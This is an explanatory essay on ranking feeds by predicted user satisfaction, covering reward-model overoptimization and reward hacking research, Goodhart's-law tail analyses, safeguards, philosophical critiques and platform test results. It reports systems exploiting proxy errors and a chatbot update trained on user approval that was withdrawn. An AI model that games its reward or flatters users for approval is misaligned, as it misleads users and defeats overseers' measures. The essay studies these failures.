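Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimizes hard against a learned model of human judgments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored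 the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. The gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized choices have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β describes how strongly the gains fall off as d grows. Both coefficients depend on the optimization method, the size of the proxy, and its training data.

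With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 on the gold score. The gain peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150 and is still 0.95 for the best of 1,000. It then falls to 0.38 for the best of a million and disappears at about 24 million. The proxy score rises throughout. The decline is slow because pressure grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

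Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Simple regressional noise would have made gains smaller than predicted but would not have reversed them, so the researchers attributed the downturn mainly to the extremal type.

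These curves measure only the gap between raters' answers and the model's predictions of them. The experiment treats the gold model's judgments as true by definition, so it cannot show what happens when raters approve of something bad for them. Gao and colleagues call this the experiment's main limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and found the same pattern. The downturn can therefore occur without an explicit score to exploit.

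The most useful recent result for a platform concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When K is smaller than log M, more optimization helps. When log M is smaller, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimization risks exploiting the model's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gains closely matched the predicted dependence on M. Taken literally, the formula means that this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

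The fuller theory replaces M with pM, where p describes how much of the data is relevant to any one prompt. This matters for recommendations because one person's rating of a chess video is little evidence of what another person will think of a makeup tutorial. A platform with a hundred million survey answers may have only a few thousand that are relevant to a particular user and kind of video.

### How the largest errors decide the outcome

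The curves show that true value can fall under strong optimization, but they don't explain why it falls with some scores and keeps rising with others. One explanation is the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Huge errors are practically impossible with a light tail, as in the normal distribution, but with a heavy tail they happen often enough to matter, though still rarely.

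*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a score as the goal plus an error and examines what happens as a platform keeps only the top-scoring items and makes that share smaller and smaller.

| Goal and error | True value as selection tightens |
|---|---|
| Both normal and independent | Keeps rising |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off |
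| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the level of a random choice |
| Worse items have heavier-tailed errors | Can fall without limit |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good item combined with a fairly large error. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error, and the item may be quite ordinary. But if the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores belong to exceptional items, and the score becomes a better guide as selection tightens.

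For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a platform can safely be. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the platform should keep at least the top 49%. At 0.99 the minimum is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. No satisfaction model comes close to that, but the rule does not always hold. In one of their examples, where the goal also had a heavy tail, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

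El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that asks a user whether the next item should have more or less of some quality. The user's answers depend partly on what the system has already shown, and the estimate of satisfaction understated this influence. They tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm and chose the one with the highest estimated satisfaction. Estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the versions, but the chosen version had an estimated score of 61,099 and a true score of 986. The best version had a true score of 56,539. The drop is so large partly because the satisfaction formula gives enormous rewards for near-perfect matches, and they do not present the simulation as compelling evidence about real feeds.

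Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar conclusion about reward models. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then relaxing the limits on optimization makes true value rise indefinitely. If errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before. They tested two open reward models and found the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too.

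This is reassuring only if errors are independent of value, and they probably are not. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Items within one standard deviation of the mean get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the scores of all other items are exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre items. An excellent item scores 6 only if its true value is six standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. A mediocre item scores 6 with an error of about three standard deviations, which happens about once in 700 cases. A satisfaction model could have this fault if viewers agreed about the best and worst videos but gave unpredictable ratings to those in between.

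Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded score prevents the most extreme outcomes. Star ratings and probabilities are bounded, which gives predicted satisfaction some protection. But if the platform ranks by that score alone, only the order matters. Rescaling every rating in the flattery example to between one and five stars would leave the same ten videos on top. A bound helps when predicted satisfaction is one term in a sum, because it limits how much that term can add to an overrated video's total score.

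### Does the argument hold for any model?

The claim that any learned model fails is too strong if failure means that the feed gets worse. Optimizing a score, however strongly, does not make the feed worse if the score equals the average true value of the items that receive it. If videos with a predicted 4.8 are worth 4.8 on average, and the same holds at every other level, then choosing a higher score always means choosing a better video on average. The score that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof has this property, despite its errors about individual items.

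The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for the items at the top of the ranking and must concern lasting benefit, not just survey answers. In the flattery example, it fails only for the ten flattering videos, but that is enough to make optimization fail.

Many errors are also harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts the errors in a reward by their effects, and finds a risk of reward hacking when a bad output scores higher than the best one. Predicting three stars for a one-star video is a large error, but a feed with plenty of videos predicted at 4.5 will never show that video. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related point about a common definition, under which a score is "hackable" if it ever ranks a worse way of behaving above a better one. Almost every realistic score is hackable in this sense, but the definition does not distinguish scores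 that lead to good results when optimized from those that lead to terrible ones.

A weaker claim holds for every learned model in the setting that Aouad and colleagues study. A finite number of answers contains a finite amount of information, so the gain has a ceiling, however the platform trains its model and however hard it optimizes. The feed gets worse only if the most overrated items are bad, there are enough of them to fill the top places, and nothing else in the ranking keeps them out of those places.

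### What safeguards can do

The simplest safeguard is to limit the weight of predicted satisfaction. Suppose the platform in the flattery example also measures watch time, which equals b plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 and is unaffected by flattery. The platform ranks videos by a weighted average of watch time and rating and shows the top 1%. With no weight on ratings, the average true value of the videos shown is about 1.2. A weight of 0.2 raises it to 1.3, because ratings are less noisy than watch time for the 990 ordinary videos. At 0.5 it drops to 1.0, and at 0.8 to −1.1. The platform needs some independent evidence of true value to find the weight beyond which relying more on ratings does harm.

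Netflix also limits the influence of its reward models by using them to weight past engagements in training. According to *GenRec* (2026), which describes a ranker built on a language model, an engagement counts for more when the reward models predict higher long-term satisfaction. The ranker still learns from what members did, so a flawed prediction is less likely to lead it toward titles that nobody has chosen. Netflix preferred this to full reinforcement learning because it was simpler, more stable and cheaper.

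Another safeguard is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) compares items that got a click on their only view with items that got clicks on half of their thousand views. A ranker that uses raw averages ranks the first group higher, because its click rate is 100%. A pessimistic ranker uses a lower estimate instead. If it subtracts two standard errors, each calculated as 0.5/√n for n views, the estimate for the first group falls from 1 to 0, while the estimate for the second falls only from 0.50 to 0.47.

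Recent work extends the idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the influence of a score wherever it is likely to be wrong, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible scores instead of one. These methods can catch errors caused by sparse data, but they do little about a flattering video with ten thousand genuine five-star answers, because the model's uncertainty about it is low and other models trained on the same answers will also score it highly.

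Fresh labels have the same limit but are otherwise more powerful. If the model overrates a video, the feed shows it widely, viewers answer new surveys, and the next version of the model can correct the mistake. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning should add β × d × log k to the true score, if α and β stay the same in each round. Going from one round to ten would therefore help as much as going from ten to a hundred. At Kuaishou's response rate, a video with a million views would get fewer than a hundred answers. That is enough to show that most viewers dislike a popular video, but not that an obscure video is a poor match for one user.

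Kuaishou has compared real user feedback with a learned reward model for training OneRec, a recommender that generates recommendations directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the reward model as susceptible to reward hacking. In one live test, training on user feedback increased time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. In another comparison, the reward model produced the larger increase in video views. These differences are small and concern engagement, so they do not show which method left users more satisfied.

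Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the score to deal with omitted goals. In their model, a person who regularly updates the score to include whatever matters most at the time can keep total value rising, provided the system changes things slowly enough and does not waste resources. The platform could also hold the omitted goals constant. For example, a rule could stop the system from reducing the variety of a feed below its current level to raise predicted satisfaction. This works only for goals that the platform has thought of and can measure.

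### How much pressure a feed exerts

However hard it optimizes, a ranker that only reorders existing videos can't find anything worse than the most overrated video in its catalog. A chatbot trained on user approval doesn't have this limit, because it can write any text that raises its score. OpenAI trained a chatbot this way for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

Picking the single best of 1,000 candidates gives a KL divergence of 5.9 on the scale that Gao and colleagues use, and their best-of-n experiments went up to about 10. Showing a random choice from the top 1% gives 4.6, and from the top 10% gives 2.3. Even these moderate amounts can be unsafe. In the flattery example, true value peaks at about 2.3 and is negative by 4.6. The risk depends on whether the stock already contains enough badly overrated videos to fill the top places.

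Counting only the ranking stage also understates the total amount of optimization. If the platform also uses predicted satisfaction to choose the thousand candidates, it is in effect searching millions or billions of videos, and it repeats the search for every user. The model can rate a video correctly for most people but badly overrate it for one person, and a personalized feed will tend to show it to that person.

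Creators add to the optimization pressure by making more of whatever the feed promotes. This process is slower than training a chatbot, but it gradually shifts the available videos toward those that score well. A test on last year's videos would miss this shift.

Newer recommenders also do more than reorder items. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) reports that a generative recommender trained on a ranking model's scores can raise those scores without improving its recommendations, because the ranking model judges unfamiliar outputs unreliably. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates personalized videos and is rewarded mainly for clicks, purchases or other conversions, and predicted engagement. The videos must meet minimum standards for quality and fit with the user's interests, so the system cannot freely sacrifice either for more engagement. But there is no longer a fixed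 stock of videos to limit what the reward can lead the system to show.

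## The case that satisfaction is the wrong target even when measured well

On the view that satisfaction is the wrong target, a feed could go badly wrong even if the platform predicted exactly how each user would honestly rate every item. Perfect prediction would leave no model errors for strong optimization to exploit, but a rating measures only how an item struck one person soon after they saw it. A video can satisfy its viewers even if it is false or harms someone else. It can also satisfy them without doing them any good, because their wants may rest on ignorance or have adapted to what was on offer.

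### YouTube's survey and the moon-landing hoax

YouTube acknowledged part of this problem in the first press account of its survey, Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017). That January, it had begun promoting videos that it predicted people would rank among the best they had watched recently. It was surveying nearly 10% of its users, and one version of the survey asked about a video from the past week, with five answers from "one of the best" through "about average" to "one of the worst."

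Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube, traced the idea to videos he had found particularly good, including a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. Nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he had liked the speech. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. YouTube added survey answers to its recommendation algorithm and gave less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, which people use for different purposes. Recommendations then accounted for 70% of watch time, up from 40% in early 2014.

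YouTube executives conceded that the survey could help misinformation spread. If a viewer reported that a video about a faked moon landing was among the best of the week, YouTube would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said the company would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things." A better model would not solve this, because the viewer's answer is sincere and the model already predicts it correctly.

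Jacob Groshek, who studied social media at Boston University, warned that recommendations could reinforce "pre-existing, flawed viewpoints." Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations before leaving Google in 2013, said, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth." He wanted the company to experiment more or give researchers its recommendation data, but feared it would not act until public outcry became severe or its methods began to reduce watch time. YouTube did not publish recommendation or satisfaction data for individual videos.

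Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, took the opposite view. He had said that filter bubbles would persist "until we decide collectively" that people should see content from someone unlike themselves. YouTube was already giving well-known media organizations more prominence in searches on trending topics and planned something similar for science. Reuters also reported that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, so its 2017 feed did not test ranking by satisfaction alone.

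### Why satisfaction catches clickbait but not falsehood

In a January 2019 post, YouTube described its move from views to viewer satisfaction as a response to complaints about misleading titles. Surveys suit that problem well, because a viewer misled by a title finds out within minutes and can give the video one star. They are less suited to a video about a fake cancer cure, because a viewer who believes it learns that it was false much later, if at all.

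The same post announced that YouTube would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. The company's examples included phony miracle cures for serious illnesses (Fortune, 2019). Satisfaction had been part of the ranking for about two years by then. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times' *YouTube is tweaking its algorithms to stop recommending conspiracy theories* (2019), the algorithm often switched abruptly from mainstream videos to extremist ones.

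In Goodrow's later account, YouTube reports that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, satisfies only a very small share of viewers. It also found that demoting salacious and tabloid videos increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Ranking by average satisfaction would push down content that most people dislike without any further rule, but a personalized feed ranks videos by each user's predicted satisfaction. If 2% of 1.5 billion users would sincerely give a hoax video five stars, an accurate model would recommend it to those 30 million people.

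YouTube therefore demotes borderline videos regardless of how viewers rate them. It says this led to a 70% fall in US watch time on recommended borderline videos from channels that viewers did not subscribe to. If so, the earlier ranking, which already included satisfaction, had produced more than three times as much of this viewing. Outsiders could not check these figures, and Mozilla criticized YouTube for dismissing independent research while refusing access to its data.

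### Harm to people outside the survey

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the top trending video on YouTube promoted a conspiracy theory that a teenage survivor was a "crisis actor," as the Los Angeles Times recalled. Its place on the trending list doesn't show that survey answers promoted it, but the example does show that harm can fall on a video's subject rather than its audience. Viewers who believed the claim might have rated the video highly, and a one-star rating from the survivor would have been one among a great many. Similarly, a post that mocks a rival political group can please everyone who sees it while harming the group.

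*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of preference. A person's welfare preferences concern what is good for that person alone, while all-things-considered preferences also include moral and social concerns. Elicited preferences are whatever people express when asked, and may match neither. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence about enjoyment, but they don't settle whether the model should write the stories, because the copyright holders have a claim too.

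A satisfaction survey has the same limitation. Asking more viewers or predicting their answers better would not help, because the missing information is about other people.

### What is good for the viewer

Whether satisfaction is the right measure of a viewer's own good depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sets out three kinds of theory, and an honest rating given right after a video would be an inadequate measure under each.

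| Theory | What makes a life go well | What the rating can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Happiness, or pleasure that outweighs pain | How the viewer feels later, such as tired or anxious |
| Desire fulfilment | Getting what one wants, or would want if informed | Facts the viewer doesn't know, and wishes about life as a whole |
| Objective list | Things that are good whether or not one wants them, such as knowledge | Whether the video provided any of them |

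Hedonism is the theory of well-being most favorable to surveys, because a rating is some evidence of how the video felt. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The machine would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that it was unreal. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism on this basis alone, since the intuition behind the objection may be mistaken.

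A false video can also be bad for the viewer. Parfit considers someone who strongly wants not to be deceived and wrongly believes that nobody is deceiving them. If only experience matters to well-being, the deception does not harm this person. But if well-being depends on whether people's desires about their own lives are fulfilled, this person is worse off without knowing it, and no survey of their feelings could reveal the loss.

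Parfit also objects to judging how well a person's life goes by adding up their fulfilled desires. He imagines someone injecting you with an addictive drug and guaranteeing you a lifetime's supply. The drug gives no pleasure, but every morning you wake with a very strong desire for it, which you can fulfil at once. Adding up fulfilled desires implies that the addiction improves your life, although you would rather not be addicted. Parfit finds this implausible and gives priority to global preferences, his term for preferences about a whole life or a substantial part of it.

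A recommender that maximizes total satisfaction can choose an evening the user would like less. Suppose that each of sixty short clips gives a user 0.2 units of satisfaction, and a film that fills the same evening gives 8. The recommender would choose the clips, which total 12, even if the user would prefer the film when comparing the two evenings as wholes. This could happen even if the user rated every item honestly and the system predicted every rating exactly.

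### Wants that adapt to what is available

People also learn to want what they can get. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks why society should judge its choices by what people want if people adjust their wants to their options. He calls such wants adaptive preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. A user whose feed has consisted of celebrity gossip for years is in a similar but much milder position. Even a perfect model would predict only how this user would rate a history documentary with their present tastes, not what they would think after watching enough of them to acquire the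 taste. YouTube's 2017 question made the problem worse, because people may judge "one of the best" against the other videos they watched recently, so some videos could qualify even in a poor week.

Some evidence suggests that using a platform affects how much people want it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that people who deactivated Facebook for an experiment valued it less afterward. They may have discovered that they could do without it, which would make the later valuation better informed. Or they may have lost a habit, in which case it is unclear which valuation to trust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preference changes that don't come from learning as the harder problem, because aiming at what people would want if they knew more doesn't help with them. A system that aims at people's current preferences instead may shift those preferences in undesirable ways.

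But observers can easily see adaptation where there is none. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that the literature is mainly about deprived people who report more well-being than their circumstances warrant, and that observers often mistake a sensible trade-off for a distorted preference. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the test is how the person appraises them. A new parent who has come to prefer ten-minute videos to films may be content with the change.

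### Whose judgment replaces the user's

A platform that overrides its users' answers must substitute another judgment, usually its own. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, argued for leaving the choice to users in an internal memo that became public in January 2020. He compared Facebook to sugar, which is best in moderation, and wrote, "Each of us must take responsibility for ourselves" (SiliconANGLE, 2020). He added that if he wanted to eat sugar and die early, that was a valid position.

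Meta's treatment of news shows how much can depend on a platform's own judgment. The company decided to make news and political content less prominent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts from 40 news organizations and found that reactions to them fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, which may have been an improvement, but the policy was a blunt way to achieve it because so much else lost reach too. Meta reversed the policy in 2025, and reactions increased again.

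Companies can also present their own judgment as that of their users. Tech Policy Press's *It's not you, Juan, it's us* points out that Mark Zuckerberg told investors that people didn't want politics and fighting to take over their experience. The day before, Facebook's ranking team had written that users decide what is meaningful to them.

A platform that defers to satisfaction still exercises judgment, because it chooses the question, when to ask it and how much weight the answer gets. A gap between satisfaction and well-being also does not automatically entitle the platform to intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can believe certain things are good for people regardless of what they want and still oppose all paternalism.

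Bosworth's argument is strongest where a video affects only the person who chose to watch it. It does not defend a video that harms a shooting survivor, because the survivor did not choose anything. False videos fall in between, since viewers may accept the risk of being wrong for themselves but also repeat the falsehood or act on it in ways that affect others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it, instead of relying on the user's preferences or the developer's. A news feed might have to meet a standard of accuracy that would make no sense for a music feed. They also accept that optimizing a learned score can be adequate for narrow tasks in which people easily weigh one value against another. Satisfaction therefore remains a reasonable target for choosing songs. YouTube likewise says that surveys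 and engagement work well for music and entertainment but not for news and science.

### Quality scores and questions about society

One alternative is to measure accuracy separately. YouTube trains classifiers on the judgments of human evaluators, who consider what expertise a video requires, the reputation of the speaker and channel, and whether the content is misleading or could cause harm. Medical doctors and other experts help with specialist topics. Strong optimization could exploit the classifiers' errors too, but the danger is limited because YouTube uses the classifiers to demote videos.

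*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a secret "news ecosystem quality" score that Facebook gave to news publishers instead of individual posts. The score normally had little effect on the feed, but Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight after the 2020 US presidential election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became more visible, and the partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

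Such measures are hard to separate from politics. People familiar with the discussions told the reporters that policy executives had vetoed a plan to notify users who interacted with false news, because it would mostly have affected people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen denied that the reason was political and said the tool was less effective than the company had hoped.

Platforms could also keep the survey but change the question. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world," and found that posts with a large reach were more likely to be rated bad. This question at least prompts people to consider others. But the respondents are still people who saw the post, and they may know little about its effects or share a prejudice against the people it harms. For judgments about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those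 whom the harm most directly affects. For example, a platform could ask members of a group about posts that target them, although the platform would then have to decide which groups to ask.

### Telling the feed what to show

A platform can also let users say what they want from the feed as a whole. On October 13, 2026, Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Meta says the recommendations can change within the same session.

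An instruction to a recommender is closer to one of Parfit's global preferences than a star rating is. A user who gives every celebrity video five stars may still ask for fewer of them after thinking about how they want to spend their evenings. The recommender could not learn this from the user's ratings or viewing figures.

The effect of a user's instruction depends on what the system does when the user's later behavior conflicts with it. Meta combines instructions with its existing signals. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the user asks it to stop and then opens one related article, a system that treats the request as one more signal might bring the subject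 back. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks a request to pause or remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the user changes it, while a request to see less of something can remain flexible.

Existing controls fall short of this. TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate subjects entirely. Requests on Meta's Threads last three days, and PPC Land notes that they are meant for temporary needs such as following a live basketball game. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter asked Instagram's version for snowboarding and soon got a clip labeled snowboarding that showed skiing. When the reporter asked for fewer ads, the app returned an error.

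European Union law requires platforms to explain how users can influence their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

Even a control that worked perfectly would not help people who never open the settings, so the platform would still need a sensible default. And instructions express only what the user wants. Someone who asks for more videos claiming the moon landing was faked has made a clear and perhaps carefully considered request, but granting it would not make the feed more accurate or less harmful to other people.

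## What platforms found when they ranked by predicted answers

Several platforms have tested using predicted survey answers to rank real feeds. They usually compare a random group of users who get the new ranking with users who keep the old one. These tests show the effects only at the weights platforms use, which may be well below the level at which optimization does harm. How much a feed can gain depends first on how well a model can predict users' answers.

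### How predictable the answers are

One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Predictions with a correlation this low may still be useful, because a single answer is a noisy record of what a person thinks. The same viewer might give a video four stars on Monday and three on Tuesday for no reason that a model could predict.

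Suppose that when people rate the same videos twice, the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5. Even a perfect model of their settled opinions would then have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with one set of answers. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives the model's correlation with the settled opinions:

0.2 / √0.5 ≈ 0.28

If the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.25, the result would be 0.4. The model is therefore more accurate than it appears, but still imprecise.

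Even a correlation of 0.2 is useful when there are many items to choose from. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the 1% of videos with the highest predictions are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Their expected gain in actual answers is:

0.2 × 2.67 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, these videos would earn about half a star more than the average video, and the top 10% would earn about a third of a star more. Viewers' settled opinions would also be higher, because random moods cancel out over many viewers. The gain in a real feed is probably smaller, since most answers are already fours and fives, videos with overestimated ratings are overrepresented at the top, and predicted satisfaction is only one term in the ranking score.

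A correlation can also come from differences between users that don't help with ranking. Some users give almost everything five stars. A model that merely identified them would predict answers fairly well, but that wouldn't help a ranker, which compares videos for one user at a time. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that a model with information only about the user and the occasion predicted answers as well as one with information only about the item and the time spent on it. Combining both kinds of information worked better than either alone.

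*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok model that predicts whether a user will say "I don't like it" about a video. Given one such response and one different response, the model scores the dislike higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But if one answer in twenty is a dislike and the model's scores are normally distributed, 77% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22 between the scores and the answers.

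Hardly anyone answers several surveys, so Yu and colleagues used likes, shares and favorites instead of survey answers to check how well the model ranks videos for a single user. The model ordered pairs of videos correctly about 72% of the time. This is encouraging, but a platform can already predict likes, shares and favorites without a survey.

Correcting for who responds makes the most difference where the fewest users answer. In the quarter of cases where TikTok users were least likely to answer, the correction raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 71% to 86%. In an earlier test by Christakopoulou and colleagues, a similar correction increased satisfaction in a live Google feed.

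### Satisfaction predicted from engagement

Facebook's satisfaction model, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, builds on engagement predictions. It can still measure something other than engagement, because what a model learns depends on its target as well as its inputs.

Suppose the ranker predicts that a user will watch two videos for equally long. The first has a 10% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a like, and the second has a 2% chance of a comment and a 9% chance of a like. A formula that adds the two percentages scores both videos at 11. If people who comment on a video without liking it usually say in surveys that they were dissatisfied, UTIS can use the same predictions to score the second video much higher.

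However, a model of this kind can't distinguish two videos with identical inputs, even if users would rate them differently. A careful documentary and a slick but misleading video might have the same predicted watch time, likes and shares. Meta has added information about the content and the user's interests and behavior, which makes identical inputs less likely, but errors in the engagement predictions can still cause errors in UTIS's predictions.

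Meta compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had previously used to guess people's interests:

| Measure | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| All videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos picked as matches that really were matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

This is a large improvement over a weak baseline. It shows that a model trained on survey answers can outperform a simple rule, but it doesn't show how much the answers add to the best possible use of engagement data.

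### What changed in live tests

Live tests are more informative, especially about outcomes the ranker was not designed to improve. If a platform ranks by predicted answers and the answers improve, its model has learned something about the survey, but the survey could still be misleading. A fall in reports of bad content is stronger evidence, because people report content for their own reasons.

Meta tested UTIS on more than 10 million users. The company has also used the model earlier in the process, to find candidate videos, and says that every use it tried improved retention.

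Google's test ran for over a month on a fixed group of users, while the system kept learning from new data. The test changed one of the systems that propose candidates, not the final ranking. The old version learned to maximize engagement alone. The new version's reward was engagement multiplied by the predicted probability of a satisfied answer, or zero if that probability was below 0.75. If engagement were measured in minutes, ten minutes at a probability of 0.8 would give a reward of 8, and ten minutes at 0.7 would give none. Without this cutoff, the system reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

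TikTok also asks some users whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, whether it is hateful, violent, sexually suggestive or bad in some other way. It adds predictions of their answers to its ranking formula.

Kuaishou trains a small, separate component of its model on questionnaires, so that the far more numerous clicks and watch times do not outweigh them. It then trains the main ranking model toward that component's ranking, rather than putting a predicted answer into the ranking formula. Li and colleagues tested the method for seven days in two parts of the platform, on about 5% of its traffic.

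In 2020, Facebook ran a 15-day test that used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question in ranking political content.

| Test | Length | Survey answers (the training target) | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | Not stated | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Engagement +5.2%, integrity violations −0.34% |
| Google | Over a month | Five stars +0.48%, one or two stars −1.89% | Likes +0.53%, dislikes −1.11%, dismissals −3.03% |
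| TikTok | Not stated | "Inappropriate" answers −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Kuaishou | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46%, retention +0.04% in both |
| Facebook political content | 15 days | Not stated | Views of misinformation −12% |

When Google ranked by predicted satisfaction, likes rose, while dislikes and dismissals fell. These results are the best independent evidence because the satisfaction model used none of the three as inputs or targets. Google also used a second model, which predicts survey answers from different information, to measure success. By that measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. This evidence is weaker because any fault in the surveys could affect both models.

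TikTok's results are a little less independent than Google's, because Yu and colleagues used reports and dislikes to judge versions of the model before testing it live, and so had already favored versions that would do well on those measures. On Facebook Reels, the 0.34% fall in integrity violations, Meta's term for problems such as bullying, nudity and misinformation, is small compared with the changes in survey ratings. Kuaishou reported no comparable measure of bad content. Its main model also learns from watch time, likes and other behavior, so most of its gains outside the questionnaire are in things the model was already trained to increase.

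The 12% fall in views of misinformation is relevant to the objection that satisfied viewers may be wrong, because it suggests that people, on average, found false political posts less worth their time even though nobody had asked them about accuracy. But most of the misinformation remained, and an average over all users does not show how much of it reached the minority who sincerely found it worthwhile.

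Facebook also tried something close to the reverse, ranking by predicted behavior and using a survey as the independent check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis in which the company ranked posts partly by the predicted chance that a user would dismiss them with the small X in the corner or give a similar negative signal. "Worth your time" survey answers improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. Platforms can therefore get some of the benefit of surveys by giving more weight to negative behavior, which, unlike survey answers, is available for every post.

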